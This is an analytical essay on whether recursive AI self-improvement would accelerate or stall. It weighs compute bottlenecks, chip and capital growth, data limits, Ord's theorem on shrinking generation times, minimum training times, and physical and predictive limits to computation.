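| σ | Maximum speed-up, compute counts for half | Maximum speed-up, compute counts for two thirds |
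|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 | 58 |
| 1 | none | none |

These limits are lower than those for human research tasks at the same σ, because a lab can move its people to the slowest task, but moving them doesn't give it more chips.

Estimates of σ for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and a figure of about 0.7 for American manufacturing would cap AI research at six times its present speed. Davidson finds any limit below 10 implausible and infers from this intuition that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. The inference depends heavily on the equal weights, because with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds, a σ of 0.83 gives a limit below 8.

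Davidson's criticism of the industrial estimates is stronger. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, whereas a self-improvement loop could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also account only for the number of workers, not their ability. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. He still gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance of a very large software explosion, meaning a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

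### Smaller and better experiments

A more efficient algorithm also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers and train twice as many test models of a given ability. The numbers of researchers and experiments then grow in proportion, so σ no longer matters. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm so efficient that a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments that once needed a data centre.

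This solves the problem only if researchers can keep experimenting on models of a fixed ability. Companies also use better algorithms to train more capable models, and if experiments have to match those models' ability, the number of experiments doesn't rise. Davidson answers that researchers could learn from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the largest models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small models to large ones doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, and a feedback loop needs that number to keep growing.

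Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI published rules for dividing compute between model size and training text. The rules needed the Chinchilla correction partly because the team had based them on models that were too small.

AI could also choose experiments better. It could find bugs before a run starts, predict which ideas will fail, and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. If a lab currently learns nothing from nine in ten experiments, perfect choices would let it learn ten times as much from the same compute, but this too would be a one-time gain. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test still chose their experiments badly. Forethought adds that some research, such as work on prompts or on the tools around a model, needs little compute.

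Davidson's best evidence against a tight limit is historical. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply over ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but by the usual measures it didn't. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, if the measured progress came from new ideas.

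### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

There is now some reason to doubt that it did. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations tested made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying their separate effects.

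They then compared the LSTM, an older network that processes text one piece at a time, with the transformer, which replaced it after 2017, across a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels. The Chinchilla correction also matters more for large models and contributes a further factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that they can reconstruct.

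Much of the measured progress therefore required no new discovery. Developers already had the transformer in 2017, and its lead over the LSTM kept growing because they trained larger models. This somewhat weakens Davidson's historical argument, since growing compute may have sustained measured progress while near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure for 2023 is extrapolated far beyond that. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the difference. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still account for most of the reconstructed gain if the difference in scaling between the designs is 25 percent larger or smaller. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had judged such scale effects negligible, but they inferred this from published models that differ in many ways at once, so the controlled comparison is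 better evidence.

If compute stopped growing, a developer would keep the gains it had at its present scale but lose the further gains from scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T².

They also reply that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up, and that with fixed chips developers would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Nobody knows how much they would find. Efficiency at small scale improved about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier, but the richest companies had little reason to concentrate on small runs. A compute limit could also make good ideas harder to recognise. A small test would have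 shown that the transformer was better than the LSTM but greatly understated by how much, and an algorithm that does worse at small scale and better at large scale would fail such a test.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

The supply of compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

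Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. For now, the hardware for running artificial researchers is growing faster than the raw compute for testing their ideas. Agents depend heavily on memory and on fast connections between chips, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation improved both. A Russian article on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that one Blackwell-generation chip, the GB300, has eight times the modelled agent capacity of the older H200. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, should bring only a further 2.2-fold increase.

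Steady growth in compute can sustain a feedback loop that would otherwise fade. In the standard model with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7, efficiency eventually doubles 2.5 times for each doubling of compute. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, efficiency would eventually grow tenfold a year. That would be extremely fast, but it would not be self-sustaining acceleration. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, efficiency growth would eventually fall to 2.8-fold a year.

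The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute by the end of that year. If they started at 20 percent and kept growing fourfold a year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80 percent of it within five years. If the world total grew 2.6-fold a year, they would reach that share in a little over three years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

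Money would then become a much tighter limit. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and it would have to more than double every year to keep compute growing fourfold a year. Five doublings would bring it to about a third of today's world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, other outside money or much higher earnings.

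Power is a slower-moving constraint. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the electricity needs of the leading systems doubled every year, while their computing performance doubled every nine months. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. If demand started at 30 gigawatts and doubled every year for five years, it would reach almost 1,000 gigawatts, roughly twice average US electricity use. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, nevertheless expects American power supply to keep up. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he says he thinks the main limit by 2030 will be chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

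### AI that pays for its own chips

Better AI can relieve the shortage by earning money that buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues studied this kind of economic loop, and Cunningham and colleagues apply that work to AI companies. Under their simplified condition, acceleration sustains itself if the contributions of three loops add up to more than 1. The software loop contributes r, and the other two are economic loops, one through training compute and data and the other through compute for research. If r is 0.7, the two economic loops must together contribute more than 0.3.

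The loop is clearly operating inside companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed several large deals for more compute. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

The whole industry can't grow this way, though a single company can by outbidding others. When demand for agents surged in early 2026, the price of renting a Blackwell chip rose 48 percent in two months, as The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports, and OpenAI had to shelve projects for lack of capacity. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but until those open, some of the extra revenue just goes toward paying more for existing chips.

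The link from AI to the wider economy is also weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies pay for most of their expansion with investors' money, so the loop currently depends on expected earnings. Expansion can therefore outpace actual revenue, but it could also stop abruptly if investors lost confidence.

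### Data that AI can and cannot make

AI developers began with a huge stock of digital text that people had written for other purposes. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares this stock to the factories that already made graphics chips for video games. Both allowed AI to grow very fast at first. People are still adding text, but the stock grows much more slowly than training runs do.

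Better algorithms can get more out of the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite two opposing views on how much this has mattered. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues think most algorithmic progress has worked this way, which would make a data shortage less likely. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Some improvements to data, such as filtering out bad text, bring a gain only once. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely if experiments showed that better data had driven most past gains.

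AI can generate its own training data in areas where it can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains the method for mathematics. A model writes many problems and solutions, and the developer trains the next model on only those that pass a check. Self-generated data also works for games. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. In these areas, the amount of training data a developer can make is limited mainly by its compute.

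Few such checks exist for a legal strategy, a management decision or a choice of research topic, so developers need experts to design the exercises and judge the results. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the supply of top specialists is limited and that rushing the work produces "slop". AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to overcome the shortage. Money can attract more experts, but training new ones takes longer.

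Some of the necessary knowledge has never been written down. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, imagines recording every employee at the chipmaker TSMC as they work and explain their jobs. He thinks it would take months to gather enough recordings, that the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and that delays like this could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

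Davidson replies that AI could learn to need far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little experience is clearly possible. This is a strong answer to a shortage of examples but a weaker one to slow feedback, because an AI that needs only three clinical trials to learn a lesson still has to wait for them to finish.

### Fast progress in mathematics and code, slower progress elsewhere

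Progress could therefore accelerate in some skills while it slows in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces value across the economy. The software loop requires only narrow capability. Much of the work of improving algorithms is easy to check, so the acceleration could extend to mathematics and programming in general.

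The growth rate of broad capability equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency. Suppose efficiency growth doubles from 60 to 120 percent a year, but the elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.2 because data on practical work is scarce. Growth in broad capability then falls from 30 to 24 percent a year. Someone who measured only algorithms would see an acceleration even though growth in practical usefulness had slowed.

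There are modest signs of this unevenness. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Software is also fairly easy to check, so this comparison is weak evidence about law or management. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August.

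An AI system skilled only in software research may not be able to relieve the shortages that limit its own improvement. It can find a better algorithm or shorten a training run, but building chip factories and power plants takes physical work, tacit knowledge and negotiations with suppliers and local residents. Rapid progress in software could therefore use up the gains available on existing chips while slower progress in these broader skills still limited growth in the supply of new ones.

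## The minimum time for one round of improvement

Even a developer with plenty of chips has to wait for each round of the self-improvement loop to finish. Some of the earliest models of an intelligence explosion relied on that wait getting shorter. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and assumed that the rate of this progress was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once artificial computer scientists matched the human ones in total capacity, the halving time would drop to two years, and cheaper machines would add artificial scientists even faster. If yearly spending initially bought a tenth of the human community's capacity, the combined community's capacity in his equations became infinite after about 11 years.

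The philosopher Toby Ord retells the idea more simply in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI does all the research behind Moore's law, and computing speed takes two years to double. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is only four years.

The example assumes that research never gets harder, but for chips this assumption makes little difference. If each doubling takes about 15 percent more research than the last, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply, the total rises only to 4.7 years. A much bigger problem is that, in the original example, the eleventh doubling would have to take about 17 hours, including the time to design, manufacture and install the new chips. Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations are breaking down.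 He predicted only that growth in the 11 years would be at least a hundredfold.

### Improvement in separate rounds

The continuous growth equation assumes that every gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one, but real improvements come in rounds. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps this short hardly matter, but a round of AI development can take months.

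Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose it is fixed at three months, and each round adds A² to a system at level A, which is an extremely steep return. If the system starts at 1, the continuous version of this equation reaches infinity after three months. With separate rounds, the level is 2 after three months, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after 15 months. It is finite at every date because only finitely many rounds have finished, and each has added a finite amount. So growth can't be singular if the generation time is fixed, however large the gain per round.

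That is not very reassuring, because in the sixth round of this example the level doubles every four days on average, although the round still takes three months. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is therefore a sign of super-exponential growth but not of singular growth, which requires the rounds themselves to get shorter.

Ord's theorem states how much shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the n-th round and ΔAₙ the gain from it. Growth is singular if and only if

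- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

For intelligence to grow without limit in a finite time, infinitely many rounds of improvement must fit into that time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Even huge gains per round can't make up for rounds whose length shrinks too slowly.

In one case that meets both conditions, the first round takes three months and each later round takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so all the rounds together take 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 months. The level starts at 1 and each round adds only 1, but infinitely many additions of 1 have no limit, so the level becomes infinite at month 30.

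Now suppose that every round doubles the level, but the n-th round takes 3/n months, so the first four last 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months. The rounds still shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total length to be finite. Rounds 3 and 4 together take more than 1.5 months, as do rounds 5 to 8, rounds 9 to 16, and each later group of twice as many rounds. This case therefore fails the condition on time, and the level never becomes infinite.

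The roboticist Hans Moravec had already found this threshold. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumes that computers produce all new knowledge. If their speed is proportional to existing knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially, but if it is proportional to the square of existing knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. If we count each unit of knowledge as a round, the n-th round takes a time proportional to 1/n in the first case and 1/n² in the second. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) narrows the gap between the two cases. Growth at a rate of A log A, as in the equation above, has no singularity, but growth at a rate of A (log A)² does.

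The theorem is correct, but it is a poor guide to which kind of growth is more dangerous. One second before its singularity, the system that adds 1 per round has reached a level of only 173. The system that doubles every round never has a singularity, but it passes that level in just over eight months.

### How short the rounds could get

Ord estimates generation times for several real loops. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Designing better pretraining, the long main phase of training, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print chip circuits with extreme ultraviolet light takes decades. These estimates are only orders of magnitude, but they differ so much that more careful figures would hardly change the argument.

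An agent can rewrite its scaffold very quickly, though it still needs time to test whether the new one works better on long tasks. A more important limit is that a better scaffold can get only so much out of the same model. So this loop would probably fail the condition on gains even if each round were almost instantaneous. Chip-making equipment may still have a lot of room to improve, but each round is slow. AI could shorten the design work, but someone still has to build the machines, test them and produce chips with them.

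Training also has a minimum time, though a less obvious one. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) analyses it in detail. A model learns from one batch of data at a time and can't start on the next until it has been updated on the last. Each batch also has to pass through the model's layers in order. More chips can share the work within a layer, but they can't remove these waits. If a training run uses a million batches and each takes at least a tenth of a second, the run takes at least about 28 hours, however many chips it uses.

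Developers can reduce the number of steps by using larger batches, but *Seesaw* (2025) explains that beyond the critical batch size, the model learns less from each piece of data and training speeds up less. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which studies models trained on the same limited text many times, extrapolates to an extreme case of this trade-off, a run that would need only 6,144 H100 chips but take 22.6 years.

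These waits aren't the main reason training now takes months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, with 2024 technology, a three-month run would become impossible at about 10³¹ operations, roughly 100,000 times the size of the largest run at that time. Chips would start to spend much more time waiting for data at around 10²⁸ operations. A developer that wanted to finish in a week would reach both limits at smaller sizes, but these were still well above the size of the largest run.

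Training takes months largely because developers choose long runs, which get more computation out of the same chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that training runs for leading language models had lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, whereas singular growth would require them to get shorter. But a run that starts too early produces a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI calculated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile when algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold.

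The length of the longest worthwhile run is one divided by the combined growth rate (continuously compounded), so faster progress shortens it. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the longest worthwhile run would last about a month. The trend toward longer training runs is therefore weak evidence about what would happen during an intelligence explosion, when developers would have a strong reason to finish sooner.

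### Can training keep up with the loop?

In their report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that training time would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it. Developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a training run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If the first run took two months and each later run took 75 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many runs would fit into eight months. If each took 90 percent as long, they would fit into 20 months.

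This meets Ord's condition on time, but efficiency used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable. The loop therefore has to be strong enough for both, and Eth and Davidson concede that it might not be. They also mention ways to avoid long training runs, such as better scaffolds, short fine-tuning or changes to parts of an existing model.

Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration of progress. His median guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double a sixth time to halve the length of training, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. The proportional delay is larger when the feedback loop is very strong. If the pace would otherwise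 double after one doubling of software, retraining raises the requirement to two.

Delays are longer in his simple simulation because it assumes AI takes over the research suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. The table shows how many months software then takes to reach infinity in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
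|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Even these delays may be too short, since the simulation assumes developers can keep training the same AI instead of starting each run from scratch. The 20 percent figure also depends on whether developers can use more efficient algorithms to train faster. An algorithm that learns in fewer steps shortens the minimum training time, but one that only reduces the compute per step may not, because the steps still have to run in order.

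All of these paths to infinity require training time to shrink to zero. A floor on training time would matter more the sooner the loop reached it. With Davidson's median figures, training time halves with every six doublings of efficiency, so cutting a run from 100 days to one day would take a trillionfold gain. Software would probably run out of improvements first. If training time halved with every two doublings, the same cut would take only a 10,000-fold gain, and a one-day floor could become a limit. A floor is therefore a better argument against the most extreme scenarios than against moderate acceleration.

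### Ord's four phases

If the generation time reaches a floor and each round then adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each round instead adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential, which Ord considers quite plausible. This second case produces the four phases mentioned earlier: growth is exponential at a human pace, speeds up while the rounds get shorter, settles into a faster exponential once they reach the floor, and levels off near the ceiling on capability. The acceleration weakens even before the rounds reach the floor, because they have less room to shrink as they approach it.

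In an example with invented numbers, each round raises capability by 50 percent. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes 20 percent less time than the one before, until a round takes the minimum time. Without that minimum, capability would become infinite after five years.

| Shortest possible round | Capability after 5 years | Capability after 6 years | Eventual growth per year |
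|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (no speed-up) | 7.6 times the start | 11 times | 1.5-fold |
| 6 months | 26 times | 58 times | 2.25-fold |
| 3 months | 86 times | 440 times | 5-fold |
| 1 month | 660 times | 85,000 times | 130-fold |

The floor prevents a singularity in every row, but with a floor of one month, few people would notice the difference between the machine-paced exponential and an explosion. With a floor of six months, growth is fast but recognisable. The example assumes that a short round brings as large a gain as a long one. If a round half as long brought only about half the gain, shortening it would hardly speed up progress, so we need to know the gain per round to interpret a falling generation time.

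Ord's argument considerably weakens the case for singular growth, but it supports the slowdown hypothesis much less than it might seem to. A minimum generation time removes one source of acceleration, but it doesn't make the growth rate fall. If each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, the growth rate keeps rising even when rounds have a fixed length. In Ord's four phases, the growth rate falls only in the last, because of the ceiling on capability. Before then, even a one-time tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

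Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later phase in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. The figures would show whether rounds were still getting shorter or had begun to approach a minimum. Even a few years of shrinking generation times couldn't prove that growth was singular, though, because the theorem also depends on every later round.

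## Ultimate limits of physics, computation and prediction

In the last of Ord's four phases, growth slows because capability is close to a ceiling. The laws of physics guarantee that a ceiling exists. To assess the slowdown hypothesis, we need to know how far it is above present machines and how early it begins to slow growth.

### The energy cost of computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

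An arithmetic operation erases several bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10, since two numbers go in and only one comes out. That puts the ceiling at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site full of its current Rubin chips at 7 × 10²⁰ such operations per second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. That leaves room for a four-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

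Ordinary silicon chips will stop improving well before that. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the standard silicon technology. A reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, and even a very lean circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers flips about 30 switches. Wires use even more energy, with one bit taking about 200 million times Landauer's minimum to cross a present-day chip. The paper's central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which could easily be five times too high or too low.

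*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second on 20 watts. The table compares each figure with Rubin's rating, using 8-bit operations for Landauer's limit and 4-bit operations for the rest. The last column assumes that efficiency keeps doubling every two years, the historical pace according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

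| | Operations per joule | Multiple of Rubin | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 5 × 10¹³ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Brain, high estimate | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 360 | 8.5 | 17 |
| Best possible CMOS chip | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 340 | 8.4 | 17 |
| Landauer's limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 4 million | 22 | 44 |

The brain figures are very rough because nobody knows what counts as an operation in a brain. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) lists estimates from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail a simulation would need.

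The pace in the last column may also be too optimistic. NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Rubin performs only 20 to 60 percent more, based on the chip power Sharma gives. Much of the recent progress came from using shorter numbers, and developers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice more. However, NVIDIA's engineers design its chips mainly for short numbers, so the 16-bit comparison understates their progress.

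Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps that erase nothing. A reversible computer could therefore avoid the limit, except when it has to erase information to correct its errors. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because such designs would require a very different kind of chip.

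### Speed, heat and distance

Energy also limits speed. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd uses this limit to calculate that one kilogram of matter could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its energy (mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules) went into computing. But the matter would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even with one error per ten billion operations, correcting the errors would release slightly more heat than the Sun.

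Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which is still almost 80 doublings beyond the speed of a Rubin chip. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off over a million times as much power as humanity now uses. Heat would limit computation long before Lloyd's bound did, unless almost every operation were reversible.

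Heat is already a practical problem. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. If a solid block of circuits becomes ten times as large in every dimension, it holds a thousand times as many circuits but has only a hundred times the surface. Power per chip roughly doubled between NVIDIA's last two generations, and its Rubin systems need liquid cooling.

Spreading chips out makes them easier to cool but slows communication between them. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, so a signal needs at least 600 cycles to cross a 100-metre hall and about 120 million to reach the other side of the Earth. A planet-sized computer could therefore do an enormous amount of work in parallel but couldn't coordinate it quickly. The delay would slow a single training run, in which each step depends on the last, but would hardly hold back a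 million AIs doing separate research, which could exchange results far faster than human scientists do.

### Problems where more computing power adds little

Some problems get exponentially harder as they grow. To break a well-designed cipher by brute force, an attacker has to try every key, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys. A computer a million times faster can search keys only about 20 bits longer in the same time. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Even if trying each one took only the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit at room temperature, the search would use the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10²² years.

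A more intelligent attacker can't change that calculation, but it could look for a flaw in the cipher or steal the key. Intelligence often helps by replacing a hopeless problem with an easier one. For example, every known method for solving SAT can take exponential time in the worst case, yet SAT solvers had the highest estimated returns to research of any software in the comparison mentioned earlier. AI developers likewise only need to find a neural network that is better than the last one, not the best possible one.

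Prediction has limits of its own. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. The forecast then stays useful for

T = 2 log₂(E/e) days

where e is the error in the initial measurements and E is the largest tolerable error. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds 2 log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Another 20 days would take a further thousandfold improvement. The real atmosphere is less generous, because its smallest errors grow fastest.

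*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that, because of chaos, no intelligence can become very good at some skills. It notes that weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about 10 days. Pinball becomes unpredictable even sooner. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the table's disks after 12 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, and quantum uncertainty eventually rules out any better measurement.

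But a player doesn't have to predict 12 bounces to win. AI Impacts points out that a machine could react faster than a person or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting chaotic events.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use a related argument to suggest that AI might gain little advantage over people in long-term planning. AI Impacts describes their evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons. AI Impacts replies that chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, so the data may reflect how people get these jobs rather than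 how much intelligence would help in them. It adds that people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

Chaos is also a weak reason to expect AI research in particular to slow down. Researchers can repeat their experiments, and they mostly care about average performance, which is often predictable even when individual outcomes aren't. For example, OpenAI used much smaller training runs to forecast GPT-4's performance.

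Other facts are unknown only because nobody has done the experiment. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models a researcher who tests one hypothesis at a time. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. A researcher with β at 0.9 is therefore at most nine times as fast as one with β at 0.1, however rare productive hypotheses are. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always picked the best hypothesis took 902 units of time when each test lasted 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test lasted one.

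The ninefold cap follows from the values Luuk chose. With β at 0.001 for the weaker researcher, the cap would be 900-fold. Every test in a simulation also has the same basic duration, whereas a better scientist might design a shorter test or answer several questions with one. Testing does cause real delays, however, as with the clinical trials mentioned earlier. Luuk accepts that these limits are weaker in purely digital work, which includes most research on AI software.

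### Which ceiling comes first

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes several limits that people often treat as one. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and it could still lose a game that heavily favored its opponent.

The available energy and matter set a tighter limit on intelligence. The solar system has only one star, and reaching others takes a long time. If a civilisation expanded at a constant speed, the volume it could use would grow with the cube of time, so each doubling would take 26 percent longer than the last. Growth in resources would then keep slowing, as the slowdown hypothesis predicts, but only after machines had used up the resources of a solar system.

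The limits of particular technologies are much closer than the ultimate ones. The best silicon chip would still be far from the best possible computer, and the best neural network might be far from the best possible algorithm. Progress could also stop earlier if the AI that starts the process lacks training data or has a weakness it can't overcome. A new technology can exceed the limit of an old one, as in Kurzweil's account of successive S-curves, but it may not arrive in time to keep growth going.

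Forethought estimates, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), how much further effective compute can grow before physical limits take effect. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software.

| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip technology | about 2 with present technology, 6 up to Landauer's limit |
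| Chip production | about 5 with solar power on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's energy |

The software figure matters most for a loop that runs on existing chips, but it is also the least certain. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. It guessed that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹, which suggests five orders of magnitude of room for improvement. It then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm.

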